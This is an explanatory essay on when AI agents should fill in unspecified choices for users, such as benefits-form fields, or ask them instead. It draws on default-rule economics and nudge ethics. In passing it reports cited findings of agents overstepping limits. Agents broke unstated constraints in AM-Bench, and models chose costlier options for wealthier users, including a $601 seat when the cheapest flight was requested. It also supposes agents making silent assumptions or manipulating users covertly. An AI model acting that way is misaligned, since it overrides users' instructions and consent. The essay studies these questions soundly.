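# When AI agents should set defaults for users instead of asking them

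## What it means for an agent to set a default

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by operating other software. It opens files, fills in web pages, sends messages and runs code. People rarely describe a task completely when they give it to an agent. Some details seem too obvious to mention, and others never occur to them. The agent has to resolve these gaps before it can finish, and its choices tend to last because people often keep what has already been chosen for them. The debate over how much latitude an agent should have, meaning how much it may decide without asking, draws heavily on an older debate in economics and law about the options that employers, companies and governments set in advance for people who do not choose.

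Suppose a woman starting a new job tells an agent to fill in her benefits forms. Four fields ask for things she never mentioned: what share of her pay goes into her pension, who receives the money if she dies (the beneficiary), whether statements come by email or on paper, and whether the plan may share her data with a partner company. Existing products come close to this. Oracle's *Benefits Plan Advisor Agent* guides new employees through enrollment, and according to Alight's *AI-powered benefits support from enrollment to everyday decisions*, 8.5 million people used that company's benefits chatbots in the 2025 enrollment season. Those products mainly explain and advise, while the agent in the example completes the forms itself.

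Researchers call a request like hers underspecified because it leaves open something the agent must settle to carry it out. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that writes research reports. They found 203 cases in which the person saw an answer and then reworded the question. In 176 of them, the final wording contained information that the first had lacked, such as a time period, the right technical term or the kind of comparison the person wanted. Three people are a small sample, and by design the count excludes cases where the first answer was satisfactory. Still, it shows that people often discover what they left out by seeing a result that lacks it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) concludes more generally that it is unrealistic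 to expect users to foresee every detail an assistant will need.

### What the agent can do with an empty field

Take the contribution rate, and suppose the agent's best guess is 5 percent of pay. It has five options.

- It can make a silent assumption: enter 5 percent, submit the form and report only that the paperwork is done.
- It can make a stated assumption: enter 5 percent, submit the form, and tell the user what it chose and how to change it.
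- It can suggest an answer and wait, so that the form shows 5 percent but goes nowhere until she confirms.
- It can put an open clarifying question to her, asking what share of her pay she wants to save, with no number attached.
- It can leave the field blank.

The agent enters the same 5 percent on the form whether its assumption is silent or stated, but stating it lets the user object. A stated assumption takes effect unless she stops it, while a suggested answer has no effect until she approves it.

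Studies of agents use similar categories. Wen and colleagues sort agents' responses to incomplete questions into Ask, Assume (the agent states its assumption and continues) and Unaware (the agent answers as though nothing were missing). An agent labeled Unaware may have noticed the gap without showing it, but the user still gets a silent assumption. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built an interface that states the agent's assumptions next to the task's requirements. The system in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) is closer to the suggested answer. Before it changes the spreadsheet, it shows an editable list of decisions the user may care about, such as how to treat missing values.

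### What happens to a blank

If an agent cautiously leaves a field blank to avoid making a decision, the user still gets a result, because the form, the pension plan or the law will have a rule for blanks.

An employee who leaves her pension contribution rate blank contributes nothing if employees have to sign up, but contributes at a rate the employer picked if everyone is enrolled automatically. Thaler and Sunstein (2003) remark in *Libertarian Paternalism* that "no law of nature" makes zero the outcome when an employee says nothing, so someone chose that default too.

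An employee who leaves the beneficiary field blank can end up sending the money somewhere she did not intend. *Plan Document Default Beneficiary* summarizes the standard option in one US plan document, under which the plan pays the employee's spouse, or her children in equal shares if she has no spouse, or her estate if she has neither. An employee who lives with an unmarried partner and skips the field has unknowingly arranged for the plan to pay that partner nothing directly.

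The statement field has the oddest rule, because leaving it blank can produce three electronic statements and one paper one, a mixture that neither box on the form describes. The US Department of Labor's *Requirement to Provide Paper Statements in Certain Cases* (2026), a proposed regulation, explains that since 2020 a pension plan may deliver documents electronically by default to anyone who has supplied a valid electronic address. The plan must first send a paper notice of the right to opt out at no cost. A 2022 statute then required most plans of the common individual-account type to send at least one statement a year on paper, unless the employee asks for electronic delivery or the plan relies on an older set of rules. Segal (2026), a benefits consultancy, reported that in May the department promised not to penalize plans that follow a reasonable reading of the statute while a final rule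 is pending.

When an agent leaves a data-sharing consent box untouched, the outcome depends first on the form's design. Leaving the box alone withholds consent if it started unticked and gives consent if it started ticked.

### Terms from economics and law

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. The default contribution to a pension plan is zero percent if employees have to sign up, and the employer's chosen rate if they are enrolled automatically. An opt-out is the step a person takes to leave a default, such as submitting a form that cancels enrollment. Stickiness is how likely people are to keep a default, including one that does not suit them. It can be considerable, as in a study cited by Thaler and Sunstein in which initial enrollment rose from 49 to 86 percent under automatic enrollment.

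Choice architecture is the wider term for how someone arranges and presents options, including their order, their wording and which box is already ticked. A nudge is a change in that arrangement that steers people's choices without removing options or changing their cost much. Thaler and Sunstein give the example of a company cafeteria director who has to put the food in some order and finds that the order affects what people eat. She is nudging people if she puts fruit ahead of dessert, but not if she takes dessert off the menu.

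Paternalism is steering or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. In a 2003 article, Thaler and Sunstein introduced the term "libertarian paternalism" for the kind that steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise. In a longer article that year, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argued that some such paternalism is unavoidable. Critics object that even gentle steering can fail to respect a person's autonomy, which is the capacity and standing to govern one's own life by one's own reasons.

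Active choosing means there is no default, and the person must pick an option before anything proceeds. Thaler and Sunstein argue that this doesn't avoid steering altogether, because the employer has still decided to require a choice, and many employees would rather not make one. *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism* (Sunstein, 2014) adds that an institution that overrides people's wish not to choose is likely to be acting paternalistically. It describes a softer version, "simplified active choosing", which asks people to choose but lets them fall back on a default. An agent could do this by asking for a contribution rate and offering to use its own figure if the user has no view.

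These terms fit the agent's options imperfectly. When the agent makes a silent or stated assumption of 5 percent, that figure is a default in the strict sense because it stands unless she acts. A suggested 5 percent is not a default, because if she ignores the message, the plan's rule for missing answers applies instead. The suggestion may still steer her, so it can work as a nudge. An open question comes closest to active choosing, but only if the agent refuses to go on without a reply. If the forms are due on Friday and she has not answered by then, whatever happens next is also a default.

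### Ends, means and permission

The agent can't tell which contribution rate the user wants. An agent may also have to decide how to achieve what she wants, and whether it is allowed to take a particular step.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same division to test agents. It includes versions of 48 computer tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints are vague or missing. The goal is the result the user wants. In one file-counting task, the agent received the name of a file but was not told what to produce from it. Context means the inputs, sources and operating details, such as which data source to trust in a sales-report task. Constraints are rules about permitted actions, access and approval, such as a scheduling task's ban on access to certain information. Agents without a clear goal mostly did not finish. Agents without constraints finished about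 as often as fully instructed ones, but almost always broke the rules they had not been given.

On the benefits forms, how much to save and who should inherit are questions about ends. Questions about means include where to look up the employee number and whether to enter the contribution as a percentage or a dollar amount. Most users would be glad never to hear about these, but some questions about means also affect ends. A fixed dollar amount does not grow when her pay does, so the choice of format affects how much she saves.

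Permission covers whether the agent may search the user's inbox for her partner's date of birth, press "submit", or consent to data sharing in her name. A good guess about her wishes does not give the agent permission. Even if the agent could predict with near certainty that she would agree to share her data, she would still not have agreed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, explains that agents now have more opportunities to act beyond what the user requested because they move across applications and make more intermediate decisions independently.

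### How an agent's default differs from an employer's

An employer typically sets one default contribution rate for everyone who joins its retirement plan, writes it into the plan's documents and doesn't change it. Employees, unions, regulators and researchers can all look it up. An agent's default can differ from user to user and change over time, and it may not be written down anywhere that others can see.

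The law review article *Deciding by Default* describes highly personalized default rules as promising because they reduce the problems of a single rule for everyone. An agent that can read a user's email could personalize defaults much more than a pension plan can. A contribution rate that reflects an employee's debts may serve her better than the company's standard rate, but it may also reflect information she would not want used. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models identical requests from invented users who differed in wealth and other circumstances, and 8 of the models systematically picked more expensive options for the wealthier users. In one run, the user asked for the most affordable flight to Chicago. The agent returned a $91 ticket when it had no personal data, but recommended a $601 business-class seat when it had access to the user's email.

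An agent also makes its choice only when it reaches the field, so there may be no rule to inspect beforehand. The choice may even vary between runs. Huang and colleagues ran every task three times on each system, and the same system often succeeded in one run and failed in another.

A default may also be invisible to the user, as when the 5 percent appears only on a form that the user never opens. In the formative study behind the spreadsheet system, participants noticed and began to question the agent's implicit decisions only after it had carried them out.

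Finally, one agent can fill in the same field for millions of people at unrelated companies. Even if it gives each user a different answer, its answers can all lean in the same direction. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had a model choose between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed. Its picks shifted toward the more popular pages, slightly when it had a profile of the user and somewhat more when it had none. In a second experiment, on films, books and podcasts, the agent without a profile leaned heavily toward popular titles, while the agent with one chose less mainstream items than the participants did. How much an agent pushes users' defaults in the same direction therefore depends a good deal on what it can learn about each person.

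### How the four fields differ

The fields look alike on the page but differ in their stakes, how easily the user can reverse a choice, how much people's preferences vary, and how well an agent could infer the answer.

| Field | Stakes | Reversibility | Variety of preferences | How well an agent could infer the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution rate | High over a career | She can change the rate at any time, but not recover years of missed saving | Wide; age, debts and income all matter | Partly, from her finances |
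| Beneficiary | High, but only if she dies | Easy while she lives, impossible afterward | Wide, and tied to particular people | Often well for a married user, badly where family relations are complicated |
| Email or paper | Low for most people | Easy | Modest; paper matters most to people with poor internet access | Fairly well, from how she handles other mail |
| Data sharing | Hard to judge without knowing the partner company | She can withdraw consent, but copies may remain | Wide | Poorly |

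Reversibility is the least straightforward of these. She can correct the beneficiary field as easily as the statement field, but only while she remembers it exists, and people forget. An advisory council to the Department of Labor examined "stale" designations, which employees had not updated after their lives changed. If an agent enters her husband's name today, it could still be there after a divorce, when she no longer wants him to be the beneficiary.

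When an agent infers preferences from past behavior, it may pick up old defaults instead. The Department of Labor assumes that about 96 percent of participants receive at least some of their benefit-plan documents electronically. Plans can deliver documents electronically unless someone objects, so the figure partly reflects that rule, and an agent relying on it could overestimate how much people like email. Thaler and Sunstein describe the same circularity in setting any default according to what most people choose.

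Sometimes a user has no preference yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) models a user's preferences as forming during the exchange with an agent, through the agent's questions, examples and explanations. A new employee who has never thought about retirement may have no contribution rate in mind. She would have to work one out if the agent asked an open question, but might start from 5 percent if the agent suggested it.

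## Models that weigh the cost of asking against the cost of a wrong guess

Questions take up a user's time and attention, and guesses are sometimes wrong. In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, Sunstein (2012) proposed comparing decision costs with error costs to decide between a default and an active choice. Decision costs are the time, effort and frustration of choosing, plus what the provider spends explaining the options. Error costs are what people lose when they end up with an option that doesn't suit them.

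Under this rule, a single default works best when the subject is confusing, people would rather not choose, and their situations are alike. Active choosing is best when people know the subject and differ in ways that matter, and whoever would set the default knows little about them. Sunstein thought that accurate personalized defaults could give people most of the benefits of choosing without the effort, as when one spouse orders for the other at a restaurant, provided that whoever sets the defaults is trustworthy. In *Active Choosing or Default Rules?* (2014), he added that people who have to choose in an unfamiliar area may choose badly, so asking can also lead to errors.

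### Three cases with numbers

The rule is easier to apply, and to criticize, with numbers in it. The figures here are invented for illustration. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, and s the chance that a wrong guess goes uncorrected, so s measures the stickiness of a bad default. An uncorrected error costs the user L, and a corrected one costs her k, the trouble of fixing it. On average, then, a guess costs

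p[sL + (1 − s)k].

Suppose a clarifying question costs q and the user always answers correctly. The agent should then guess when the expected cost of guessing is less than q, and ask when it is more.

On the benefits forms, the agent can ask the new employee whether she wants email or paper statements, or it can guess from her other mail. Its guess is wrong one time in ten. Half of those errors go uncorrected and cost her $10 each in nuisance, while the other half cost $2 each to fix. A guess therefore costs 0.1 × (0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $2), or $0.60, on average. If answering a question costs her $1, the agent should guess.

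The result is very different for the contribution rate. Suppose the agent guesses wrong six times in ten, she leaves four out of five wrong rates in place, an uncorrected error costs $2,000, and a correction costs $20. A guess then costs about $962 on average, so the agent should ask even if working out the answer takes her a whole afternoon, worth $200 to her. Nearly all of the $962 comes from errors she never corrects, so making corrections cheaper would help only if it also led her to make more of them.

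In intermediate cases, the best option is to guess and tell the user. Suppose the agent must decide whether to send her statements to her work address or her personal one. Its guess is wrong three times in ten, an uncorrected error costs $20, a correction costs $2, and a question costs $3.

| What the agent does | Chance an error goes uncorrected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a silent assumption | 0.8 | $4.92 |
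| Asks a clarifying question | – | $3.00 |
| Makes a stated assumption | 0.2 | $1.88 |

The last figure includes $0.20 for the time she spends reading the agent's note. Asking costs less than a silent assumption here, but stating the assumption costs least, because she catches most of the errors and has nothing more to do when the guess is right. This advantage depends on her reading the note. If she missed more than about 41 percent of the errors, asking would be cheaper.

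### Careless answers and long lists of questions

The calculation so far assumes that the user answers every question correctly. If she gives a wrong answer with probability e, asking costs q + e[sL + (1 − s)k], and its only benefit is to reduce the probability of error from p to e. Suppose one in five of her answers about the address is wrong, and she is as unlikely to revisit her own answer as she is to revisit a silent assumption. Asking then costs $6.28, compared with $4.92 for guessing silently. If she approves whatever the agent suggests, e equals p and the question adds a cost without preventing any errors.

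Grouping small questions can make asking cheaper than guessing. For 20 fields like the one for statement format, guessing all of them costs $12, and asking about each one separately costs $20. But much of the cost of a question may be the interruption. If the interruption accounts for $0.80 of each dollar and the answer for $0.20, the agent can ask all 20 questions in one message for $4.80. That saves money only if she keeps paying attention. If more than 6 percent of her answers are wrong, guessing would have cost less, even though 10 percent of the agent's own guesses are wrong.

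The agent also needs an accurate estimate of how often its guesses are wrong. If it estimates a 10 percent chance of getting the statement format wrong when the true chance is 60 percent, it will guess, at an expected cost of $3.60, to avoid asking her a question that costs $1. Later sections cover how well current agents judge when to ask.

### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, made a similar comparison for software that could also do nothing. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, presents it as the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems. Horvitz tested it on LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that ran alongside Outlook's email and calendar. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something or see her calendar. It then filled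 in an appointment for her to edit and save, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing.

Horvitz gave each option two utilities, or scores from 0 to 1, one for if the user wants the service and one for if she doesn't. Suppose the scores are as follows.

| | She wants to schedule | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If g is the probability that she wants to schedule, the expected utility of each option is the average of its two scores, weighted by g and 1 − g. That gives 0.2 + 0.8g for acting, 0.8 for asking and 1 − 0.8g for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when g is below 25 percent, asking is best between 25 and 75 percent, and acting is best above 75 percent. If asking scored less than 0.6 in both columns, the software should never ask. It should do nothing when g is below 50 percent and act when g is above 50 percent.

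The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action bothers people more when they are deep in another task. If the score for an unwanted action dropped from 0.2 to 0, LookOut would need to be 80 percent sure before acting. Someone in a hurry loses more when LookOut doesn't provide help they want. If the score for that failure dropped to 0, LookOut should start asking once it was 20 percent sure. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

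Timing also affects how much a question burdens the user. In Horvitz's studies, LookOut users generally wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help with scheduling, so the program waited longer to offer it. The program could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent that has no idea of the right contribution rate could fill in the rest of the form and leave that field to the user.

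LookOut's questions were fairly safe to ignore. If the user didn't reply, the program made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, and she could still open the calendar herself. An unanswered question on a benefits form has consequences, because the plan applies its own rule for blanks at the deadline. An agent using Horvitz's method on the form would have to score "do nothing" separately for each field, and the score could be very low for the beneficiary field.

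### Procrastination and the case for making people choose

LookOut could treat each message separately, but an employer usually has to choose one arrangement for the whole workforce, including people who intend to change a default and keep putting it off. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) modeled this choice and studied records from a large US financial services company.

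Until November 1997 the company required new full-time employees to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join its 401(k), a US workplace retirement account. About 5 percent failed to return it. The company then moved enrollment to a telephone line for administrative convenience, and employees who never called stayed out of the plan. After three months on the job, 69 percent of the employees who had to return the form had enrolled, compared with 41 percent of those hired a year later under the telephone system. The later group took 30 months to reach the same level. At nine months, average contributions, counting people who contributed nothing, were 4.8 percent of pay in the first group and 3.6 percent in the second. The deadline doesn't seem to have made people choose carelessly, since the rates they picked were similar on average to the later group's rates after 30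 months.

This was a natural experiment without random assignment, and the company also added loans and more investment funds to the plan at the same time. Carroll and colleagues argue that those changes made the plan more attractive, so the form's true effect was probably larger than the gap they measured. The form also wasn't quite active choosing, because the company treated a missing form as a decision not to enroll, though it didn't publicize that rule.

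In their model, each employee has an ideal contribution rate and starts at the default. Each period she stays there, she incurs a loss proportional to the square of the difference between the two rates. Opting out takes effort that varies from period to period, so she may sensibly wait for a quiet week. She may also procrastinate. To represent this, the model has her multiply all future losses and effort by a number β between 0 and 1 when she decides what to do today. At β = 0.5, for example, she gives them half the weight she gives today's.

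Invented numbers in the model's equations show why this matters. Suppose the effort of opting out varies evenly between $0.25 and $1.75, averaging $1, and the wrong rate costs an employee a third of a dollar per period. An employee with β = 1 opts out once the effort falls below $1.25. Her eventual effort and her losses while waiting total about $0.92 on average, less than the $1 average if her employer had made her choose immediately. An employee with β = 0.5 waits until the effort falls below $0.75, and her total averages about $1.17, so she would have been better off if her employer had made her choose.

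A procrastinator also loses most when the default is moderately wrong, because the error is big enough to hurt but too small to get her to act. She loses little if the default is almost right, and she changes it immediately if it is absurd. The company's records fit part of this account. Under the telephone system, where the default was zero, employees who eventually chose higher rates tended to enroll sooner. Similarly, an agent's plausible wrong guess could do a user more harm than a ridiculous one. The simple formula misses this because it treats s and L as unrelated.

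When employees' ideal rates vary widely, any single default leaves many of them in that costly middle range, and procrastination makes the range more costly, so Carroll and colleagues find that varied preferences and procrastination together favor active choosing. When employees procrastinate little and want similar rates, a default near the middle of those rates works best. If they procrastinate little but want very different rates, the employer can do better with a default near one end. Employees who want a rate far from the default opt out at once, while those who want one closer to it can wait for a convenient moment. When procrastination is severe, active choosing is best even if preferences differ only slightly.

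The same reasoning covers personalized defaults based on imperfect information. The relevant variation is then among people who receive the same default. For an agent, that variation is the uncertainty left after it has used all its information about the user. It may have her age, pay and debts but not her partner's savings, so a wide range of contribution rates could remain plausible.

### When the user knows less than the agent

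Carroll and colleagues assume that employees know their own best option better than the employer does, and that the default doesn't change their view of it. They think this is reasonable for contribution rates. In a survey they cite, workers put their ideal saving rate at 14 percent of pay on average, close to what many experts would recommend, and two-thirds recognized that they were saving too little. The assumption is less reasonable for investment funds, where many people know little and some take the default fund as advice. They therefore suggest asking employees how much to save but giving them a default fund. An agent could likewise ask users about the choices they understand well and set defaults for those they don't.

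People who lack information may also opt out of a default that suits them. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) builds a theory of default rules around the cost of information, with these uninformed opt-outs at its center. In the simple formula, users change the agent's choice only to correct a mistake. But a user who reads that the agent chose an unfamiliar fund might switch to a familiar one with higher fees, leaving her worse off than if the agent hadn't told her.

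Carroll and colleagues also report on a survey about retirement saving that researchers mailed to 1,503 employees at another company who had not enrolled in its plan. Of the 123 who replied, and so had thought about the plan, 3.3 percent enrolled within four months, compared with 3.7 percent of the others. The people who replied were few and selected themselves, but the result is a reason to doubt that stating an assumption will by itself prompt many corrections. If the note about the email address left s at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the stated assumption would cost $4.04 and the agent should ask.

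Simplified enrollment raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points over the usual arrangement, in which people who did nothing stayed out. In one version, employees received a postcard with a contribution rate and investments already filled in, and had only to sign it and mail it back. The postcard reduced the paperwork and also made the decision easier, since employees could compare one proposal with staying out instead of working through every possible combination. An agent's suggested answer makes deciding easier in much the same way.

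### Choosing the default that fewest people leave

In 2003, Thaler and Sunstein suggested an informal rule of picking the default that the fewest people opt out of. That default may not be the option most people prefer. Sunstein imagines 55 percent of people slightly preferring A while 45 percent strongly prefer B, and concludes that B is probably the better default. The rule can give the same answer. Suppose opting out costs $5, the majority would pay $1 to have A, and the minority would pay $20 to have B. Then 45 percent of people would opt out if A were the default, and nobody would if B were.

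Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, tested default contribution rates in models with realistic figures. The best default depended on whether people keep defaults because of the effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention or anchoring on the number they see. But they found that minimizing opt-outs was a reasonable rule of thumb, because it left people only slightly worse off even when another default would have been better.

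*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) explains why the rule works and where it fails. Suppose opting out costs each employee $30 of effort. An employee with β = 1 keeps the default if it costs her less than $30. Her loss grows with the square of the distance between the default and her ideal rate, and ideal rates are spread roughly evenly near the default. Employees who keep the default therefore lose $10 on average, a third of the maximum. They each save $30 of effort, for an average net gain of $20, so the employer should want as many people as possible to keep the default.

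If employees give future losses only a quarter of their proper weight, they keep the default until it costs them $120, and those who keep it lose $40 on average. They save only $30 of effort, so on average they would have been $10 better off leaving. Keeping the default becomes a net loss on average once the weight on future losses, β, falls below one third, and the best default is then the one that leads the most people to opt out. These results are exact only as the cost of opting out approaches zero, but in simulations they were a decent guide at substantial costs too.

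Large biases do less damage to the rule when many people want exactly the same option, or when there are only a few options to choose from. Many of those who keep a well-chosen default then have precisely what they want, and minimizing opt-outs remains sensible. But the rule can also fail when biases are small:

- People who find it hard to opt out may want different things from everyone else. A simple count gives them too little weight, because keeping a suitable default saves them more effort.
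- One person's choice may affect others, as with organ donation, or the employer may disagree with employees about how much they should save. The default that fewest people leave may then be far from the one that serves the employer's goal.

Large biases are especially awkward for an agent's developer. If few users change a setting that the agent chose, the setting may suit them, or they may be putting off the change. Goldin and Reck estimate how this ambiguity affects the best policy for 401(k) plans. They start from "revealed" opt-out costs, which are how costly opting out would have to be for employees' behavior to make sense. If less than 6 to 9 percent of those costs, about $120 to $180, reflects a real burden that policymakers should count, employers should promote active choosing. Otherwise they should minimize opt-outs. These figures imply a revealed cost of around $2,000, which is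 high for filling in a form. A developer who inferred q, the cost of a question, from users' reluctance to answer could overestimate it in the same way.

### When choosing changes what people want

In all of these models, the user already has an ideal option that the agent or employer tries to match. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell explicitly exclude the effort people may need to work out their own preferences. The new employee might spend a minute entering a contribution rate and several evenings deciding what it should be. If she just answers the agent's question with the first number that comes to mind, asking takes little of her time but may not achieve much.

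The default can also change how much an option is worth to the user. Sunstein asked two groups of about 75 law students to imagine a job at a law firm with a salary of $120,000. One group started with two weeks of vacation, and the median student would give up at most $6,000 in pay for two more. The other group started with the extra two weeks, and the median student wanted at least $13,000 to give them up. The job was hypothetical, but the result makes L hard to define, because students valued the same two weeks about twice as much when they started with them. In two online experiments, described in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse found that the default and the wording of the question each influenced the preferences people formed about further contact from a website.

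Choosing may also have value in itself. In comparing defaults with active choosing, Sunstein's *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)* (2017) considers whether people find choosing a burden or a pleasure and whether learning is important, and *Choosing Not to Choose* adds the value of developing one's own preferences. The formula could include this by subtracting a value v from the cost of a question. In the statement example, a v of just over $0.40 would make asking worthwhile. For the contribution rate, most of v might come years later, when an employee who once worked out how much to save has to revise the figure after a raise or the birth of a child.

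Subtracting v doesn't work as well for the data-sharing box. If the agent were 99 percent sure she would agree, the formula would favor ticking the box unless the stakes were very high, because nothing in it represents permission.

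## Arguments over autonomy, manipulation and paternalism

Suppose the new employee wants to save 5 percent of her pay, and the agent enters that figure without asking. The cost formula gives no reason to object, because the guess was right and she spent no time on it. Some philosophers and lawyers would still ask why the agent picked the number, whether she could have noticed, and whether she had handed over the choice. They developed their arguments mainly for governments, employers and websites, and some apply to agents better than others.

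### Influence that bypasses deliberation

*Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length from Hausman and Welch's 2010 essay *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*.

1. A person's autonomy includes control over her own evaluations and deliberation.
2. Someone who sets a default because people tend to leave defaults alone moves them by something other than rational persuasion.
3. Setting such a default therefore diminishes their autonomy, even though it removes no options.

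Hausman and Welch imagine a government that flashes the message "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. Unlike a driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine, these viewers never decide whether to comply. Hausman and Welch conclude that gentle influence can be more intrusive than open coercion.

Hausman and Welch accept that shaping a choice is permissible if inertia or framing would unavoidably shape it anyway. They also ask whether an intervention distorts a decision more than doing nothing would. If the employer's plan sets a 3 percent rate for anyone who leaves the field blank, the employee's inertia would settle her rate with or without the agent, so she has no less control at the agent's 5 percent than she would have had at 3. Hausman and Welch still see a difference, because anyone who deliberately shapes another person's choice imposes their own will on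 that person.

Whether an agent acts paternalistically when it sets a user's savings rate to 5 percent depends on why it picked that number. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, calls a policy paternalist if it is meant to benefit a person by replacing her judgment with the policymaker's on a matter that is properly hers. He rejects Thaler's much wider usage, which would count giving someone accurate directions to the subway. By Hausman's definition, an agent is not acting paternalistically if it enters 5 percent because it predicts the user would pick 5 percent, but it is if it predicts she would pick 2 percent and enters 5 because she ought to save more. The form looks the same in both cases, so she can tell the difference only if the agent gives its reason.

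### Whether the user could notice

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, observes that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges typically "work better in the dark". People buying a new car are prone to add an expensive radio, though they would never spend that much on the same radio a day later. Once someone points this out, they try to be more consistent. Bovens takes this as a sign that they were not fully in control before. Applied to a default, his argument is:

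1. A person acts autonomously when she acts on considerations that she can endorse as reasons.
2. The mere presence of a number in a field is not a reason to prefer that number.
3. A person who keeps the number only because it was there does not keep it autonomously.

Letting an agent set defaults may still respect a user's autonomy overall, even if she doesn't accept each default autonomously. Bovens gives the example of a dieter who rearranges his own fridge. He isn't acting autonomously when he picks the carrots because they are in front, but he was when he put them there. A user who tells an agent to handle the dull parts of a form is doing something similar.

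What keeps people from choosing well also matters. Bovens lists ignorance, inertia, weakness of will and queasiness, and he uses queasiness to explain why many people who don't object to organ donation never sign up. In all four cases, a nudge can bring a person's choice into line with her wider preferences. Naming a beneficiary probably involves queasiness too, since it requires thinking about one's own death. Other nudges push people toward something they don't believe is good for them, either because the benefit goes to society or because they think a statistical pattern doesn't apply to them. For example, an agent might know that most people the user's age regret saving less than 5 percent, but the user might be right that she won't regret it.

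Bovens's test for an acceptable nudge is whether a watchful person could, in principle, recognize it as it happens. A cafeteria customer can see that the fruit comes first and reach past it, but nobody can spot a subliminal message. An agent passes this test if it tells the user what it assumed, but fails if it silently enters the assumption on a form she never opens, even if it means to help her. A general warning in the terms of service that the agent may fill in missing details doesn't help much, because it doesn't show what the agent chose for her.

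Bovens's account also applies to the earlier problem of agents mistaking old defaults for preferences. Someone who keeps a rate after a nudge prefers it in one sense, but Bovens would call the preference genuine only if it fits her wider preferences and would last without the nudge.

### Hidden influence and constant adjustment

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, to manipulate someone is to influence her decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting her weaknesses as a decision-maker. This is a direct concern for agents:

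1. Intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's judgment is manipulation.
2. An agent with access to a user's messages and habits can learn which settings she never checks.
3. A developer could therefore manipulate her through an agent's silent assumptions, without removing an option or telling a lie.

An agent's silent assumptions can be manipulative, but most of them probably aren't. An agent that puts a user's date of birth in the format a form requires, without telling her, exploits no weakness. Disclosure also doesn't rule out manipulation, because a guilt trip can work on someone who sees exactly what is going on. If the agent showed her a high contribution rate and asked whether she really wanted to leave her family unprotected, the pressure would be open but arguably still manipulative.

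Yeung (2017) coined the word "hypernudge" for steering by systems that continually gather data about people and rearrange their options in response. Her concern can take this form:

1. People can resist a fixed default partly because they can learn about it, compare it with other people's and object.
2. A system that keeps adjusting to each person gives them little that is stable to learn about or compare.
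3. Notifying each person and getting her consent is therefore not enough to make such steering legitimate.

The best argument for personalization is that uniform interventions often miss the people they are meant for. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) cites evidence that calorie labels affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. It also cites a study in which the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warning labels on sugary drinks. Automatic enrollment can do nothing for employees who would have joined anyway, while harming some who would be better off outside the plan but never opt out. Personalization could spare people interventions that would not help them.

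This answers the objection to personalization in general, but not Yeung's point about consent. An agent can use the same data to find the rate a user wants or one she won't notice, and a developer who earns commission from a pension provider has a motive to prefer the second. A dated list of every setting the agent chose, with its reasons, would at least give her a stable record to inspect.

### Whether some default is unavoidable

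Thaler and Sunstein's general answer to such objections is that someone has to set a default. The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture* reproduces an abstract in which Sunstein puts this bluntly: nature nudges, and so do the weather, customs and markets. The argument is:

1. Every way of presenting options influences people, and silence always has some consequence.
2. It is pointless to object to something nobody can avoid.
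3. People can reasonably object to particular defaults, but not to defaults in general.

The first premise applies to agents as well as employers. If the user ignores every message, the plan's rule for choices left blank applies. Even an open question has to be worded in some way and put somewhere in a sequence. Sunstein accepts that active choosing needs some rule for people who refuse to choose.

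But the agent didn't have to enter 5 percent. Hausman and Welch excuse shaping people's choices only when it is unavoidable, and an agent already talking to a user can often avoid it by asking a question. The difference between agents and employers is one of degree, since employers can ask too, as the company studied by Carroll and colleagues did with its 30-day form. But an employer needs a rule for everyone who doesn't reply, while an agent can often wait for the user's answer before submitting the form.

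An agent has an excuse for setting a default if it can't reach the user before the deadline. It has a partial excuse when there are many blanks. A packet of benefits forms might have 60, and an agent that asked about all of them would be little help. The agent has to set some defaults, but it didn't have to set the user's contribution rate, so it needs a reason for guessing that while asking about something else.

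### When asking is the paternalistic option

Sunstein disputes the assumption behind the arguments so far, that asking people is more respectful than setting defaults for them, in *Choosing Not to Choose* and in his shorter essay on active choosing.

1. An institution acts paternalistically when it doubts that people's own choices will serve them well and tries to change those choices for their own good.
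2. Some people choose not to choose.
3. An institution that makes them choose anyway, because it believes choosing is good for them, is trying to change that choice for their own good.
4. The institution is therefore acting paternalistically.

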